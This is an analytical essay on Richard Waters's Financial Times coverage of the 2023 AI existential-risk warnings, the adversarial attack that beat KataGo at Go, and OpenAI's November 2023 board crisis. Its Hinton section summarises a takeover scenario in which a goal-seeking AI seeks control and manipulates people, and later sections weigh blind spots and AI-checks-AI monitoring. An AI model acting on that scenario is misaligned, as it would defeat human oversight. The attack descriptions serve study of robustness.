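# Richard Waters's Financial Times coverage of the 2023 debate over AI and existential risk

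## Richard Waters and the three AI warnings of 2023

In 2023 some of the best-known researchers and executives in artificial intelligence (AI) warned that the technology might endanger humanity. In March more than a thousand people signed an open letter asking AI developers to pause training their most powerful systems. At the start of May the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton left Google to speak about the dangers of AI. At the end of that month several hundred researchers and executives, including the heads of leading AI companies, signed a one-sentence statement that named extinction as a risk. All three warnings came within about six months of the launch of ChatGPT, the OpenAI chatbot that brought generative AI (AI that produces text, images or other content on request) to a mass public.

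Richard Waters covered these events from San Francisco for the Financial Times (FT), the London business newspaper. He ran the paper's bureau there from 2002 until March 2024, then became its technology writer-at-large, a new post for analyses and columns, according to Roush's *FT expands its San Francisco operation* (2024). The Computer History Museum's short biography, *Richard Waters*, lists his earlier posts as Wall Street reporter, New York bureau chief and editor of international capital markets.

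The warnings were about existential risk, which means a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. A future in which people survive but permanently lose control of their affairs would count as an existential catastrophe, so someone can take existential risk seriously without expecting everybody to die. Lost jobs, fake news and biased software do not count unless they grow to that scale. In 2023, people often failed to distinguish these harms from existential ones.

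### What a byline can show

How much an article reveals about its writer's opinions depends on the type of article. A news report is poor evidence of what its writer thinks. The journalist chooses which facts and voices to include, and in what order, but the opinions are those of the people in the story. Several reporters may also share the work, and an editor may write the headline.

A long analysis gives the journalist more room to interview people who disagree about a question and try to reach an answer, which may be the journalist's own or come from a well-placed source near the end. *Generative AI* (Waters, 2023), published in January, took this form. It covers the race to bring AI into the mainstream and the threat this could pose to people's jobs and other parts of their lives. The audio version runs sixteen minutes.

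Readers can fairly hold the writer of a signed column to the case it makes. If Waters quoted a scientist's claim about extinction in a news report, that would show that he thought the scientist worth hearing. If he made the same claim in a column without attributing it to anyone else, that would show that he believed it.

### The pause letter

*Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, began the year's public argument. The institute is a non-profit campaign group led by Max Tegmark, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The letter is dated 22 March, but the FT reported that it was published on the same Wednesday as a British government white paper on AI, which places it on 29 March.

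The signers argued that AI systems were starting to compete with people at general tasks, and that the companies building them were racing to produce systems that nobody, including the builders, could "understand, predict, or reliably control". They thought the decision whether to create such systems was too large for "unelected tech leaders". They wanted developers to proceed only once they had good reason to be confident that the effects would be positive and the risks manageable, with stronger reasons required for larger possible effects. They also cited OpenAI's own statement that independent review before the training of future systems might become important "at some point", and replied: "We agree. That point is now."

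The open letter "Pause Giant AI Experiments" asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The pause should be public and verifiable and cover every important developer, and governments should impose a moratorium if the companies did not agree quickly. Laboratories and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety rules, and outside auditors would check that systems following them were "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The letter also called on policymakers to create dedicated AI regulators, track large pools of computing power, require watermarks on synthetic content, establish legal liability for harm, and fund safety research.

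The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), published two days after the letter, proposed a way to judge whether a system is "more powerful than GPT-4". The institute wrote that most researchers accept the total computation used in a training run as a good proxy for a system's power, so a pause could apply to runs above some threshold. Products already on the market and most AI research would continue as before. The institute also conceded that the governance it wanted would take longer than six months to build, so the pause makes more sense as a way to create political will than as a period in which anyone expected to solve the problem.

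Existential risk took up only part of the letter. Of its four central rhetorical questions, one concerned propaganda and another the automation of jobs. The other two asked whether people should build minds that might eventually replace them, and whether to "risk loss of control of our civilization". The institute's staff wrote the text in consultation with Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two prominent AI professors, and with the heads of several other AI organisations. Everyone else saw it only when asked to sign. A signer could have cared mainly about propaganda and jobs, so the signatures show broad support for a pause but less about why each person wanted one.

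The Irish Times also ran the FT's news report, without a byline, as *Elon Musk and other tech experts call for ‘pause’ on advanced AI systems*. Its authorship remains unconfirmed. The reporters counted more than 1,100 signers within hours of publication. Besides Bengio and Russell, they named the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the writer Yuval Noah Harari, the former presidential candidate Andrew Yang and the founders of the start-ups Stability AI and Character.ai. Engineers and researchers at Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, Google and Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, had also signed. None of the first 1,000 signers identified themselves as an OpenAI employee.

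The reporters also noted that Elon Musk, the most famous signer, was among the institute's biggest funders, and that he had helped to found OpenAI, left in 2018 and since become critical of it. These facts were useful in a first-day story, given the later dispute over the signers' motives. The reporters quoted the letter at length but did not quote any outside critic of it. For context, they reported that Britain was about to ask its existing regulators to deal with AI without giving them new powers or extra money, and that the European Union was preparing a law with fines of up to €30 million or 6 per cent of a company's global turnover. They added that some large technology companies were cutting their AI ethics teams.

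By 31 March, days after the letter's release, four AI experts whose work it cited had expressed concern about it, Reuters reported in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. Somebody had also shared the letter on social media before its planned release, and pranksters or opponents had added names without permission. The institute then tightened its checks on signatures and vouched for the names at the top of the list.

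The signatures eventually passed 30,000, but no pause followed. Aguirre (2024) wrote in *The Pause Letter*, a review of the first year for the institute, that the companies had, if anything, "sped up".

### Hinton leaves Google

Hinton's warning carried a different kind of weight because he had helped make the technology possible. He had worked since the 1970s on neural networks, computer systems loosely modelled on the brain, and shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Bengio and Yann LeCun. Google bought his small company for $44 million in 2013. On 1 May 2023 the New York Times published an interview in which Hinton, then 75, explained his decision to leave Google.

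Hinton left Google mainly so that he could talk freely about "the dangers of A.I.", as Prakash (2023) recounted in *‘The Godfather of A.I.’ just quit Google*, an article for Fortune. He feared that cheap fake text and images would leave ordinary people unable to tell what was true, that AI would take over more than drudge work, and that nobody could stop "bad actors" from misusing it. In a March interview with CBS, he said that until quite recently he had expected general-purpose AI in 20 to 50 years, but now thought it might take 20 years or less. Age was also a factor in his departure, as he felt "too old to do technical work", according to *Hinton Leaves Google With Regrets*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

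None of this is an argument for existential risk, but Hinton gave one in a public talk that week, which MIT Sloan reported. He argued that an AI system with goals would soon work out that more control over its surroundings helps with almost any of them, so it would seek control even if nobody had told it to. If it were also much cleverer than people, it could get its way by manipulating them, having learned how from every novel ever written and from Machiavelli. Cutting it off from machinery would not help much, because it could persuade people to operate the machinery for it. The argument depends on two large assumptions, that AI systems will pursue goals of this sort and that they will become much more intelligent than people. Hinton's standing in the field does not by itself establish either.

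Hinton presented no list of demands and had not signed the pause letter, but he told the New York Times that companies should not scale the technology up further "until they have understood whether they can control it". Taken literally, that is stricter than the letter's six-month pause, because Hinton's condition might take many years to meet.

The FT followed with a profile, which appeared in The Irish Times as *Why ‘godfather’ of AI Geoffrey Hinton quit Google to speak out about risks*, again without a byline. The profile focuses more on Hinton's character than on technology, and it attributes his decision to leave Google before speaking out, despite his influence there, to loyalty. People who knew him well said he never aired grievances against an employer in public. When Google's work with the US military troubled him in 2018, more than 4,000 colleagues signed a letter of protest, but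 Hinton did not sign it and went to see co-founder Sergey Brin instead. Bengio told the FT that Hinton could have kept his job and gone public, but that "his sense of loyalty is such that he wouldn't".

Hinton's move from Carnegie Mellon University to Canada in 1987 was a precedent. Bengio said Hinton left partly because he was uneasy that the US military was paying for much of his research. In 2023, an academic colleague gave Hinton the final push to speak out.

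The profile suggests that Hinton did not resign in protest at Google. He called the company "very responsible to begin with" and argued that it had little choice but to compete once Microsoft had put OpenAI's technology on the market. This places the blame on the competitive pressure facing all the firms rather than on Google's conduct, and the pause letter's signers had made the same complaint in March. The profile is less useful for judging whether Hinton was right about extinction, because it quotes no sceptics. The other two people quoted, Bengio and Russell, had both advised on the letter. The profile does correct the impression from Fortune's headline that Hinton regretted his life's work. On stage two days after the headline, he said that the current stage of AI had not been foreseeable, "so I don't really have regrets about what I do".

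### The extinction statement

On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published the shortest of the warnings, a single sentence. Its signers wanted the world to treat reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" as a priority, along with pandemics, nuclear war and other dangers to whole societies.

The organisers deliberately kept the statement to one sentence. The center's director, Dan Hendrycks, told the New York Times that they had not wanted to push "a very large menu of 30 potential interventions", because a long list "dilutes the message". Cristina Criddle included his explanation in the FT's news report, *AI executives warn its threat to humanity rivals ‘pandemics and nuclear war’* (Criddle, 2023). The pause letter had lost support among people who shared the signatories' worries but disliked the proposed remedy. Because the new statement proposed no remedy, Sam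 Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who had just asked the US Congress for a licensing system, could sign it alongside Bengio, who had asked for a halt.

More than 350 people signed, among them Hinton, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, and Microsoft's chief technology officer and chief scientific officer. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) noted that no leaders from Meta had signed. The center had confirmed each signature by email or personal contact.

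According to its preamble, the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* was meant to open up discussion and create "common knowledge" of how many experts took the most severe risks seriously. A belief is common knowledge when everyone who holds it knows that the others hold it too, and knows that the others know. A researcher who worries privately about extinction may keep quiet for fear of looking foolish. A public list of eminent names removes much of that fear, though it supplies no evidence that the worry is correct.

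Not all of the signers thought AI might cause extinction. Bruce Schneier, a well-known writer on computer security, signed the statement but wrote two days later, in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*, "I actually don't think that AI poses a risk to human extinction." Schneier had read the sentence as grouping AI with pandemics and nuclear weapons as risks to take seriously without panic, and spending as much effort on AI as on future pandemics seemed "a really low bar". Schneier admitted to having paid too little attention to the word "extinction", and resolved to stop signing group statements.

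Schneier also agreed with the commentators Seth Lazar, Jeremy Howard and Arvind Narayanan, who suspected that most signers thought runaway AI was some way off and would need a scientific advance that nobody could yet foresee. If so, they argued, more urgent harms deserved more weight, such as rising inequality and the use of AI by governments and companies against people's freedom. Their claim about most signers was a guess, and Schneier's case shows only that not all 350 signers believed in a risk of extinction.

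Schneier complained about the New York Times and the BBC, whose headlines both used the word "extinction". Criddle's headline left it out and compared AI's threat with pandemics and nuclear war, which is rather close to what Schneier thought he was signing. It still goes further than the statement, because the signers only said how much priority the risk should get, and one can give two dangers the same priority without thinking them equally large or likely. In fairness to the FT, the headline of the center's own press release put the risk "on Scale with Nuclear War".

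In a smaller slip, Criddle later described the pause letter as an attempt to halt what its signers called an "arms race". The letter refers to an "out-of-control race" and a "dangerous race", but not to an arms race. That phrase was the reporters' own wording in the FT's March report, which put only "dangerous" in quotation marks.

### What Waters signed

No news report or column by Waters on any of the three warnings has been found. Other FT journalists covered much of the wider debate. In September, *The global race to set the rules for AI* (Criddle, Espinoza and Liu, 2023) analysed the competing approaches to regulation. Madhumita Murgia and John Thornhill presented the FT podcast series *Superintelligent AI*, which featured both Hendrycks and sceptics such as LeCun. The division of labour at the paper may partly explain this pattern. By early 2024, Murgia led a global AI team from London,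 while Waters ran a bureau.

Waters's signed pieces from around that time are mostly about business. In *Falling costs of AI may leave its power in hands of a small group*, which came out in audio on 21 March, about a week before the pause letter became public, Waters (2023) argued that plunging prices would make it harder, not easier, for start-ups to challenge the industry's most prominent companies. This concern about power has something in common with the signers' objection to leaving large decisions to unelected executives, but it is not about extinction and does not depend on AI escaping human control.

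At the end of the year, Waters (2023) asked in *The AI revolution's first year* whether anything had changed. The article covered the hopes of the chief executives of Microsoft and Google, who likened generative AI to earlier technological upheavals. The signed article that deals most directly with existential risk is one Waters wrote with Thornhill in November, after OpenAI's board dismissed Altman.

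In *When machines outsmart their human designers*, an undated Financial Times podcast episode, Waters interviewed Russell, one of the people behind the warnings, about the dangers of AI and how developers should build machines to avoid them. His choice of guest shows only that Waters was interested in the subject.

Waters's clearest signed piece on the calls for regulation that followed the warnings is *How will AI be regulated?* (2024), whose audio version dates from June of that year. It discusses the European Union's AI Act, the first law to make companies liable for the effects of large, general-purpose AI systems. It contrasts the law with the position of critics who wanted regulators to step in only when needed, and dwells on the difficulty of writing rules for a "moving target". The pause letter's signers had wanted to deal with that difficulty through a six-month pause.

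## Technical evidence: what AI could do and where it failed

In January 2023, two months before the pause letter, Waters was writing about more ordinary dangers than extinction. *How will AI affect individuals?* (IADS, 2023), a digest from a department-store association, appears to summarise his analysis of generative AI from that month. The digest doesn't give the article's title or author, but the subject, month and publisher match.

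In 2012, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton won an annual image-recognition contest with a system called AlexNet and set off a race to bring AI into everyday use. Businesses were soon using machine learning to spot credit card fraud and choose online advertisements. By early 2023, companies were also testing generative systems on video, music, computer code and ideas for new drugs. Eric Boyd, Microsoft's head of AI platforms, expected generative systems to change how people interact with computers.

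The main obstacle was that nobody could completely trust these systems, because they could produce believable results that were wrong. A company could have someone check the output before release, but the quality of the check depended on the person doing it. Experts disagreed about whether to limit access to the technology or spread it as widely as possible.

The analysis also covered floods of misinformation and the effect on jobs, especially in design and writing. Some people expected AI to amplify human creativity, while others thought it would take the human element out of creative work. Getty Images and three artists had just sued AI companies for using copyrighted pictures, and the fight over training data looked as if it might matter as much as the smartphone industry's patent wars. Of these problems, unreliability matters most for the later debate, and Waters returned to it within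 weeks.

### A blind spot in Go

In February, Waters (2023) reported in *Man beats machine at Go in human victory over AI* that Kellin Pelrine, an American player one level below the top amateur rank, beat a leading Go program in 14 of 15 games. Two blogs that reposted the article credit it to Waters.

Go players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid, trying to surround the opponent's stones and enclose the most space. Computers had seemed unbeatable at the game since 2016, when DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol four games to one. AlphaGo is not publicly available, but Waters wrote that the programs Pelrine beat are considered equally strong.

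Pelrine found the winning tactic with help from a program built by FAR AI, a Californian research firm. The program had played more than a million games against KataGo, one of the strongest Go systems, in search of a "blind spot". The tactic was an adversarial attack, an input or strategy chosen to exploit a hidden weakness in an AI system. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) explained how the attack worked in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*.

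The attacking program started with random play against an early, weak version of KataGo and faced stronger versions as it began to win. Each version stayed fixed during training. The attacker could submit any position to KataGo's neural network and see the response, which helped it predict KataGo's next move, but it had no access to the network's internal settings. It trained only on its own moves, so it learned to beat KataGo rather than imitate it. The first attacker won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. The researchers blocked that trick and repeated the process, and the second attacker found the tactic that Pelrine later used.

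The tactic is to let the program build a ring-shaped group of stones, then slowly surround it with a larger loop while playing distracting moves in other corners. Closing the loop captures the whole ring, and the program usually loses. Pelrine told Waters that the bot did not react even when the encirclement was nearly complete, though "as a human it would be quite easy to spot". Wang and colleagues found that KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning typically stayed above 99 per cent for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

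The attacker won 97 per cent of its games against KataGo when KataGo was set to play well above the level of the best human players. Letting KataGo search further ahead helped, but it still lost 72 per cent of 50 games with ten million steps of search per move, which takes more than an hour on a good home computer.

Yet the attacker was bad at Go. Tony Wang, a novice on the research team, beat it in both of the games listed in *Human games*, the team's online record. The attacker could beat KataGo, and KataGo could beat professionals, so the attacker's losses to a novice are strong evidence that it had found a particular flaw in KataGo and had not become a better player overall.

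Pelrine studied the attacker's games and then, without computer assistance, played 15 games against a bot built on KataGo, the strongest bot available on the Go server KGS at the time. Even in the game he lost, the encirclement worked, but the bot had enough points elsewhere to win. Pelrine also beat the bot after giving it nine extra stones at the start. A top human player with that advantage would almost never lose to anyone.

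Waters quoted three people about the result, all of whom co-wrote the paper: Adam Gleave, FAR AI's chief executive; the computer scientist Stuart Russell; and Pelrine. The article makes Gleave's role clear but introduces Pelrine only as an American player and Russell only as a Berkeley professor. David Wu, who created KataGo, and others confirmed the flaw independently, so this does not undermine the result. But most readers would have taken Russell, who made the article's boldest claim, for an outside commentator.

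### Does the flaw extend beyond Go?

Russell said the discovery pointed to a fundamental flaw in deep learning, the method of training many-layered neural networks used in today's most advanced AI. In his view, such systems "understand" only the kinds of situation they have already encountered and cannot generalise as people do. He told Waters that people had once again been "far too hasty" in crediting machines with superhuman intelligence.

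Gleave was more tentative. The researchers did not know the exact cause, but he thought the programs had probably seen too few examples of the tactic in training because players rarely use it. If that were the whole explanation, training on more examples should solve the problem.

KataGo's developers had already begun to test this in December 2022, by starting a small share of KataGo's training games from positions in which the trap was being set. The original attacker then won none of 50 games against a later version of KataGo. But after Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further, it won 47 per cent of games against the same version at a superhuman setting, using a slightly different form of the encirclement.

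In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defences. The first was already in newer versions of KataGo, which had trained on many more examples of the trap. A new attacker still won 56 per cent of games against the May 2024 version, even with a great deal of search. The second defence was nine rounds of attack and repair. The final version of KataGo could beat all the attackers from earlier rounds, but a new one, trained with less than 5 per cent of the computing power used for the defended program, won 81 per cent of games at a moderate search setting. More search cut that attacker's success to 4 per cent, though another attacker remained effective. The third defence was a Go program built on a different kind of neural network, which lost 78 per cent of games to a retrained attacker.

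The examples protected the programs against attacks they had seen but did not teach them the general idea of a surrounded ring. A human beginner who grasps that idea can cope with all the variants. This is good evidence for Russell's view as far as Go is concerned. Changing the network did not help, so Tseng and colleagues suspected the training method, in which a program plays only against itself and may never explore such positions.

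The evidence for other kinds of AI is weaker. Waters wrote, without attributing the claim, that most widely used AI systems share the weakness, including ChatGPT. The experiment tested only Go programs, and Wang and colleagues acknowledged that these might be unusually vulnerable. Waters's claim is reasonable if it means only that other systems also fail when someone designs an input to defeat them. Tseng and colleagues cited research showing this for image classifiers and language models. The Go games cannot establish the much stronger claim that chatbots fail for the same underlying reason.

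### Why a hidden flaw is little comfort

KataGo still plays far better than any professional in ordinary games, and Wang and colleagues called it "superhuman" in the title of their paper. Russell warned against that word, but his warning is consistent with their use of it if he meant general intelligence rather than skill at Go. A system can be superhuman on average and still play worse than a beginner in a few situations. The Go result is therefore evidence against inferring from a program's victories that it understands the game as a person does, only better.

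AI's failures do not show that it is safe, because unreliable systems can do harm when they fail. Wang and colleagues gave automated trading and self-driving vehicles as examples. Gleave told Waters that companies were deploying very large systems "at scale with little verification". Such harms need not be existential, but they get worse as people hand more decisions to AI.

People might be able to use a blind spot to stop a very capable AI system that seeks control, the scenario that worried Hinton, but they would have to find it first. Enthusiasts and professionals used KataGo for years after its 2019 release without anyone exploiting this weakness, as far as the researchers knew. The attacker needed a huge number of practice games against an opponent that never changed, and people trying to stop a dangerous system might not get any practice.

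The result also makes safety harder to certify. An outside auditor of the kind the pause letter called for could have watched KataGo play thousands of normal games and had no reason to suspect that an amateur could beat it 14 times out of 15. Russell doubted that machines were superhuman but evidently still worried about where they were heading, since he advised on the pause letter a few weeks later.

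### The same caution in 2018

Waters was reporting doubts about deep learning well before ChatGPT. In an article that Mitsubishi Heavy Industries republished in MHI Spectra as *Why we are in danger of overestimating AI* (2018), he wrote that the technology was "in danger of being overrated" and needed considerably more work before it could match human intelligence. He also credited it with reading medical images as well as a radiologist could and with big advances in speech recognition and translation.

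Most of the critics Waters interviewed or cited thought deep learning was missing something basic. Dave Ferrucci, who had led IBM's Watson project, called it a statistical technique for finding patterns without real understanding. The psychologist Gary Marcus feared that inflated expectations would lead to another "AI winter", a collapse in interest and funding like that of the 1970s. Marcus also pointed to a case in which pictures of turtles had fooled a network trained to look for rifles, so Waters had already covered the idea of an adversarial attack five years before the Go story.

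The article also touched on existential risk. Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, argued that if Elon Musk and the philosopher Nick Bostrom were going to talk about "superintelligence", the public needed sceptics such as Marcus "to provide a reality check". Waters included this opinion in an article that made a similar argument.

Waters took a similar line on jobs that October in *Artificial intelligence*, an FT Big Read (Waters, 2018). He began by saying that the human race was "not on the scrapheap after all", then added, "Or at least not yet." He reported that most AI experts expected people to go on working alongside machines. The "machine takeover" in the subheading referred to employment, so the article should not be read as a verdict on extinction.

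Some of the 2018 criticism is now out of date. Etzioni said that no deep learning program had the common sense of a small child, and he and Ferrucci expected progress to require other approaches to AI. Waters mentioned recent research that might overcome some of the limits, including unsupervised learning, in which a system learns from unlabelled data. Developers later built the language models behind ChatGPT largely by training them to predict unlabelled text.

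### Hard mathematics and coffee mugs

By late 2026, Russell's claim that these systems cannot go beyond familiar situations no longer held in its strong form. AI had performed at gold-medal standard in the world finals of the ICPC, a university programming contest, and had helped make computer-checked progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the flow of fluids. That progress was new, so the systems could not have copied it from their training data.

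*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contrasts such achievements with failures on simple tasks. Its test has 544 questions in groups of four close variants. One question shows coffee mugs and asks how many at the front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

The five best of 18 models answered between 96 and 98 per cent of the questions correctly on a single try. When they had to be right across repeated tries and all the variants in a group, their average fell to 86 per cent. The best score was 92 per cent, by OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*. Some fall is expected, because a model with a 97 per cent chance of answering each question correctly will get four in a row right only about 89 per cent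 of the time if its errors are independent. The fall still matters to someone who wants to leave a model to work unsupervised, because such work usually involves many steps.

These scores probably overstate how often models fail on easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one model in an earlier panel had got it wrong. They also favoured questions on which a failure would look absurd. People also get easy questions wrong. Nine people averaged 83.7 per cent on SimpleBench, a set of written everyday-reasoning and trick questions, and its makers have since crossed out their statement that humans outperform every model they tested.

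The remaining weakness is mostly in vision, which accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers in Kelly and colleagues' test. Giving models more time to reason helped much less with pictures than with text. Models also showed consistent weaknesses on *HumanSightBench* (2026), a set of 2,876 visual questions that people find easy. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a study of 24 models on intuitive visual tasks, perception errors caused 53 per cent of failures and abstract reasoning errors only 5 per cent.

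In these tests, unlike the Go experiment, no opponent was adapting its play to defeat the models. But one result in *Humanity's Sixth Sense* resembles Pelrine's win over Leela Zero, a separate Go program, with a tactic developed against KataGo. On tasks that at least five models failed, typically 80 per cent of the failures had the same cause. If models share weaknesses to that extent, using one to check another's work will catch fewer mistakes than people might hope.

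## OpenAI's 2023 crisis as a test of company promises

On Friday 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, then reinstated him the following Tuesday. OpenAI had made the board responsible for putting safety ahead of profit, but when the directors used their greatest power, they had to back down. Waters and Thornhill (2023) analysed the episode for the FT that week in *OpenAI and the rift at the heart of Silicon Valley*. Waters's Go story had been about the limits of AI systems, while this article was about the people who build them and whether anyone can trust a company to restrain itself.

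Waters and Thornhill began with Altman, whom they called the "embodiment of a contradiction". After the launch of ChatGPT he had toured the world, meeting heads of state and promoting AI. He had also warned that the systems OpenAI hoped to build might lead to human extinction. They wrote that many onlookers wondered why companies were racing each other to build something so dangerous.

The two positions are consistent if Altman believed that somebody would build the technology anyway and that a careful company should build it first. But that defence works only if the company is more careful than its rivals, and outsiders need some way to check. OpenAI's unusual structure was supposed to assure them.

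### Why a safety laboratory needed $13 billion

Waters and Thornhill traced the conflict to OpenAI's need for capital. The company began in 2015 with Altman and Elon Musk as its first co-chairs. Its mission was to lead research into building humanlike AI safely. Its researchers came to rely on ever-larger language models, which were expensive to build. Microsoft put in $1 billion in 2019 and had committed a total of $13 billion by the time of the crisis.

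The 2019 investment led OpenAI to create a commercial subsidiary to exploit its technology. A non-profit board kept control of the whole enterprise. Its main duty was still to make sure that advanced AI benefited humanity, whereas most boards run a company on behalf of its shareholders. *What the chaos at OpenAI says about the future of the industry* (2023), a Columbia Journalism Review newsletter article, called OpenAI "a beast with two masters".

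In Waters and Thornhill's account, OpenAI's need for money brought two Silicon Valley philosophies into conflict. One was optimism about what venture capital and ambition can do, which Altman had seen firsthand as head of the start-up incubator Y Combinator. The other was long-termism, the view that the interests of people far in the future should weigh heavily in today's decisions. Two of the four directors who dismissed Altman, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, had connections to effective altruism, the movement from which long-termism grew. Toner was director of strategy at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, and McCauley was a technology entrepreneur.

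The article's best evidence that safety divided the company is a paper Toner had co-written. In it, she and her co-authors implicitly criticised Altman for releasing ChatGPT without "detailed safety testing", and wrote that excitement over the chatbot had led other companies, including Google, to "accelerate or circumvent" their own safety and ethics reviews.

Waters and Thornhill did not mention Altman's reported quarrel with Toner over the paper. According to reports that CJR summarised, Altman confronted her, complained that the paper was too hard on OpenAI and too kind to its competitor Anthropic, and then allegedly tried to remove her from the board. Toner and her fellow director Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, reportedly took this as evidence that he did not have the company's best interests at heart. If these reports are right, the quarrel began with safety but was also an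 ordinary struggle for control of the board, which the article's contrast between two philosophies leaves out.

### Five days in November

The board explained the dismissal only by saying that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it. It put the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, in charge, then on the Sunday replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming service Twitch. Microsoft, which was pressing for Altman's return, promised to hire him, and anyone who followed him, into a new research subsidiary. By Monday, 747 of OpenAI's 770 employees (97 per cent) had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and reversed its decision.

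Microsoft's offer made the employees' threat to quit believable, because they could all go to work there together. The directors legally controlled the company, but much of its value lay in people who could leave that week.

The board could still have refused to give in. In their letter, as CJR reported, staff accused the board of telling managers that allowing the company's destruction would be "consistent with" its mission. This makes some sense for a non-profit whose purpose is to prevent harm, since it might prefer no company to a dangerous one. But most of the researchers would probably have continued their research at Microsoft, outside the non-profit's control.

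Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. Sutskever had been leading a project that year to prevent a future "superintelligence" from subjugating or wiping out humanity, so the board lost the director most directly involved in work on existential risk. Bret Taylor, a former chair of Twitter, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined. Adam D'Angelo, the fourth director who had voted to dismiss Altman, stayed. But Altman lost his own seat on the board, and the new directors agreed to commission an investigation. OpenAI published a summary of the findings in March 2024, attributing the dismissal to a breakdown of trust and not to concerns about product safety or the pace of development.

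OpenAI's old board never told employees that a particular model was dangerous, so nobody knows whether they would have revolted against a decision made on those grounds. The crisis is strong evidence that formal control counts for little when staff and the main investor unite against it, but weaker evidence that a board could not stop a dangerous project if it explained the danger.

### One company's flaw or the whole industry's?

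Waters and Thornhill asked whether the crisis came from a flaw in OpenAI's design or offered "a glimpse into a wider rift in the industry". If it was a design flaw, other companies could avoid it by writing better rules. A wider rift would be harder to avoid, because every company that needs billions of dollars to compete would face similar pressure.

Other writers took sides. Engelsberg Ideas' *OpenAI's dual personality disorder* blamed the crisis on OpenAI's structure, arguing that OpenAI had split itself into "two entirely incompatible companies" under one board, which made the crisis look inevitable in retrospect. The Economist's *The Sam Altman drama points to a deeper split* (2023), published two days after Altman's dismissal, described an industry-wide fight between "doomers and boomers".

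Waters and Thornhill leaned towards the second view without fully committing to it. Their headline places the rift at the heart of Silicon Valley rather than OpenAI, and most of their explanation concerns beliefs and incentives that other companies share. But in the closing paragraphs they wrote only that OpenAI's handling of the aftermath "may help show" how well its competitors would cope. They also noted that the new board had yet to explain what had gone wrong. Their caution was reasonable, because it is hard to tell whether other companies have the same problem until someone has established what it was.

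Comparing companies with different designs would answer the question better, and the article briefly looks at two. Waters and Thornhill wrote that Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in 2020 because they doubted its commitment to safety. Personal grievances and disputes over control also played a part, according to a timeline by the technology news site The Decoder. Anthropic had accepted minority investments from Google and Amazon but let the members of an independent trust appoint some of its directors. DeepMind's founders had fought for more independence within Google, which had bought the company almost a decade earlier, to guarantee that their research would always be used for good. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other AI research teams, though DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis led the combined unit.

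DeepMind's experience supports the idea of a wider rift. Its founders also struggled to keep their research separate from the interests of the company paying for it, and they had no non-profit board whose poor design could explain the problem. Anthropic provided no evidence either way in 2023, because its trust had not yet had to overrule anybody. The trust might protect directors from investors who want to remove them, but it could not stop employees from resigning together. At OpenAI, the threat of a mass resignation made the board's position hopeless.

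The two explanations also overlap. OpenAI's design failed because the board's authority depended on the cooperation of people who had strong reasons to resist it. A different charter might have made the directors harder to remove, but the research would have been just as expensive.

### Can companies regulate themselves?

The article's harshest judgement is that attempts at self-regulation are "doomed to fail", which Waters and Thornhill attributed to unnamed critics. The three people they quoted by name on the subject were more specific.

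Stuart Russell said OpenAI's founders had recognised that "the commercial impulse could lead to disaster" and had now "succumbed" to it themselves. He thought greed was only part of the explanation, because the "sense of power and destiny" that comes from transforming the future is also hard to resist. Similarly, an unnamed investor who knew Altman well said that Altman took the risks seriously but wanted to be "one of the great people in history". If they are right, a limit on profits would remove only part of the temptation.

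Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who helped to shape effective altruism, said the board held power on paper, and Altman had presented the company that way. But much of the power seemed to Ord to belong to "Altman personally, and the employees and Microsoft". He still gave OpenAI some credit for having been accountable to something other than profit. He did not know whether anyone could resolve such tensions, and he saw no alternative, since he did not "see governments doing anything".

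Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a prominent supporter of effective altruism, favoured "thoughtful governance structures" but said the crisis had shown them to be "less robust than one would hope". He concluded that the world needed to "step up its regulation game".

All three men were already worried about existential risk, so their disappointment with OpenAI is more informative than their agreement that the stakes were high. Waters and Thornhill disclosed that Ord sat on an advisory board with Toner and McCauley. They did not mention that Tallinn had led an early funding round at Anthropic, which might have been useful to readers of an article comparing the two companies. They also reported that some of OpenAI's investors had seen the dismissal as the company working as intended, but did not develop that view.

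Ord's remark about governments does not fit well with what they were doing at the time. That month 28 countries, including the US and China, had attended a British summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, and two more summits were to follow in South Korea and France. Britain and the US were setting up institutes to test the leading companies' models, and Britain had commissioned a scientific report from Yoshua Bengio. Waters and Thornhill called agreement that the risks deserved attention "only the first step", and noted that regulators would struggle while leading scientists disagreed so widely about AI's abilities and future. Before the crisis, Toner had told an FT podcast that the field was more like alchemy than rocket science: "You just throw things into the pot and see what happens."

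### OpenAI and Anthropic after the crisis

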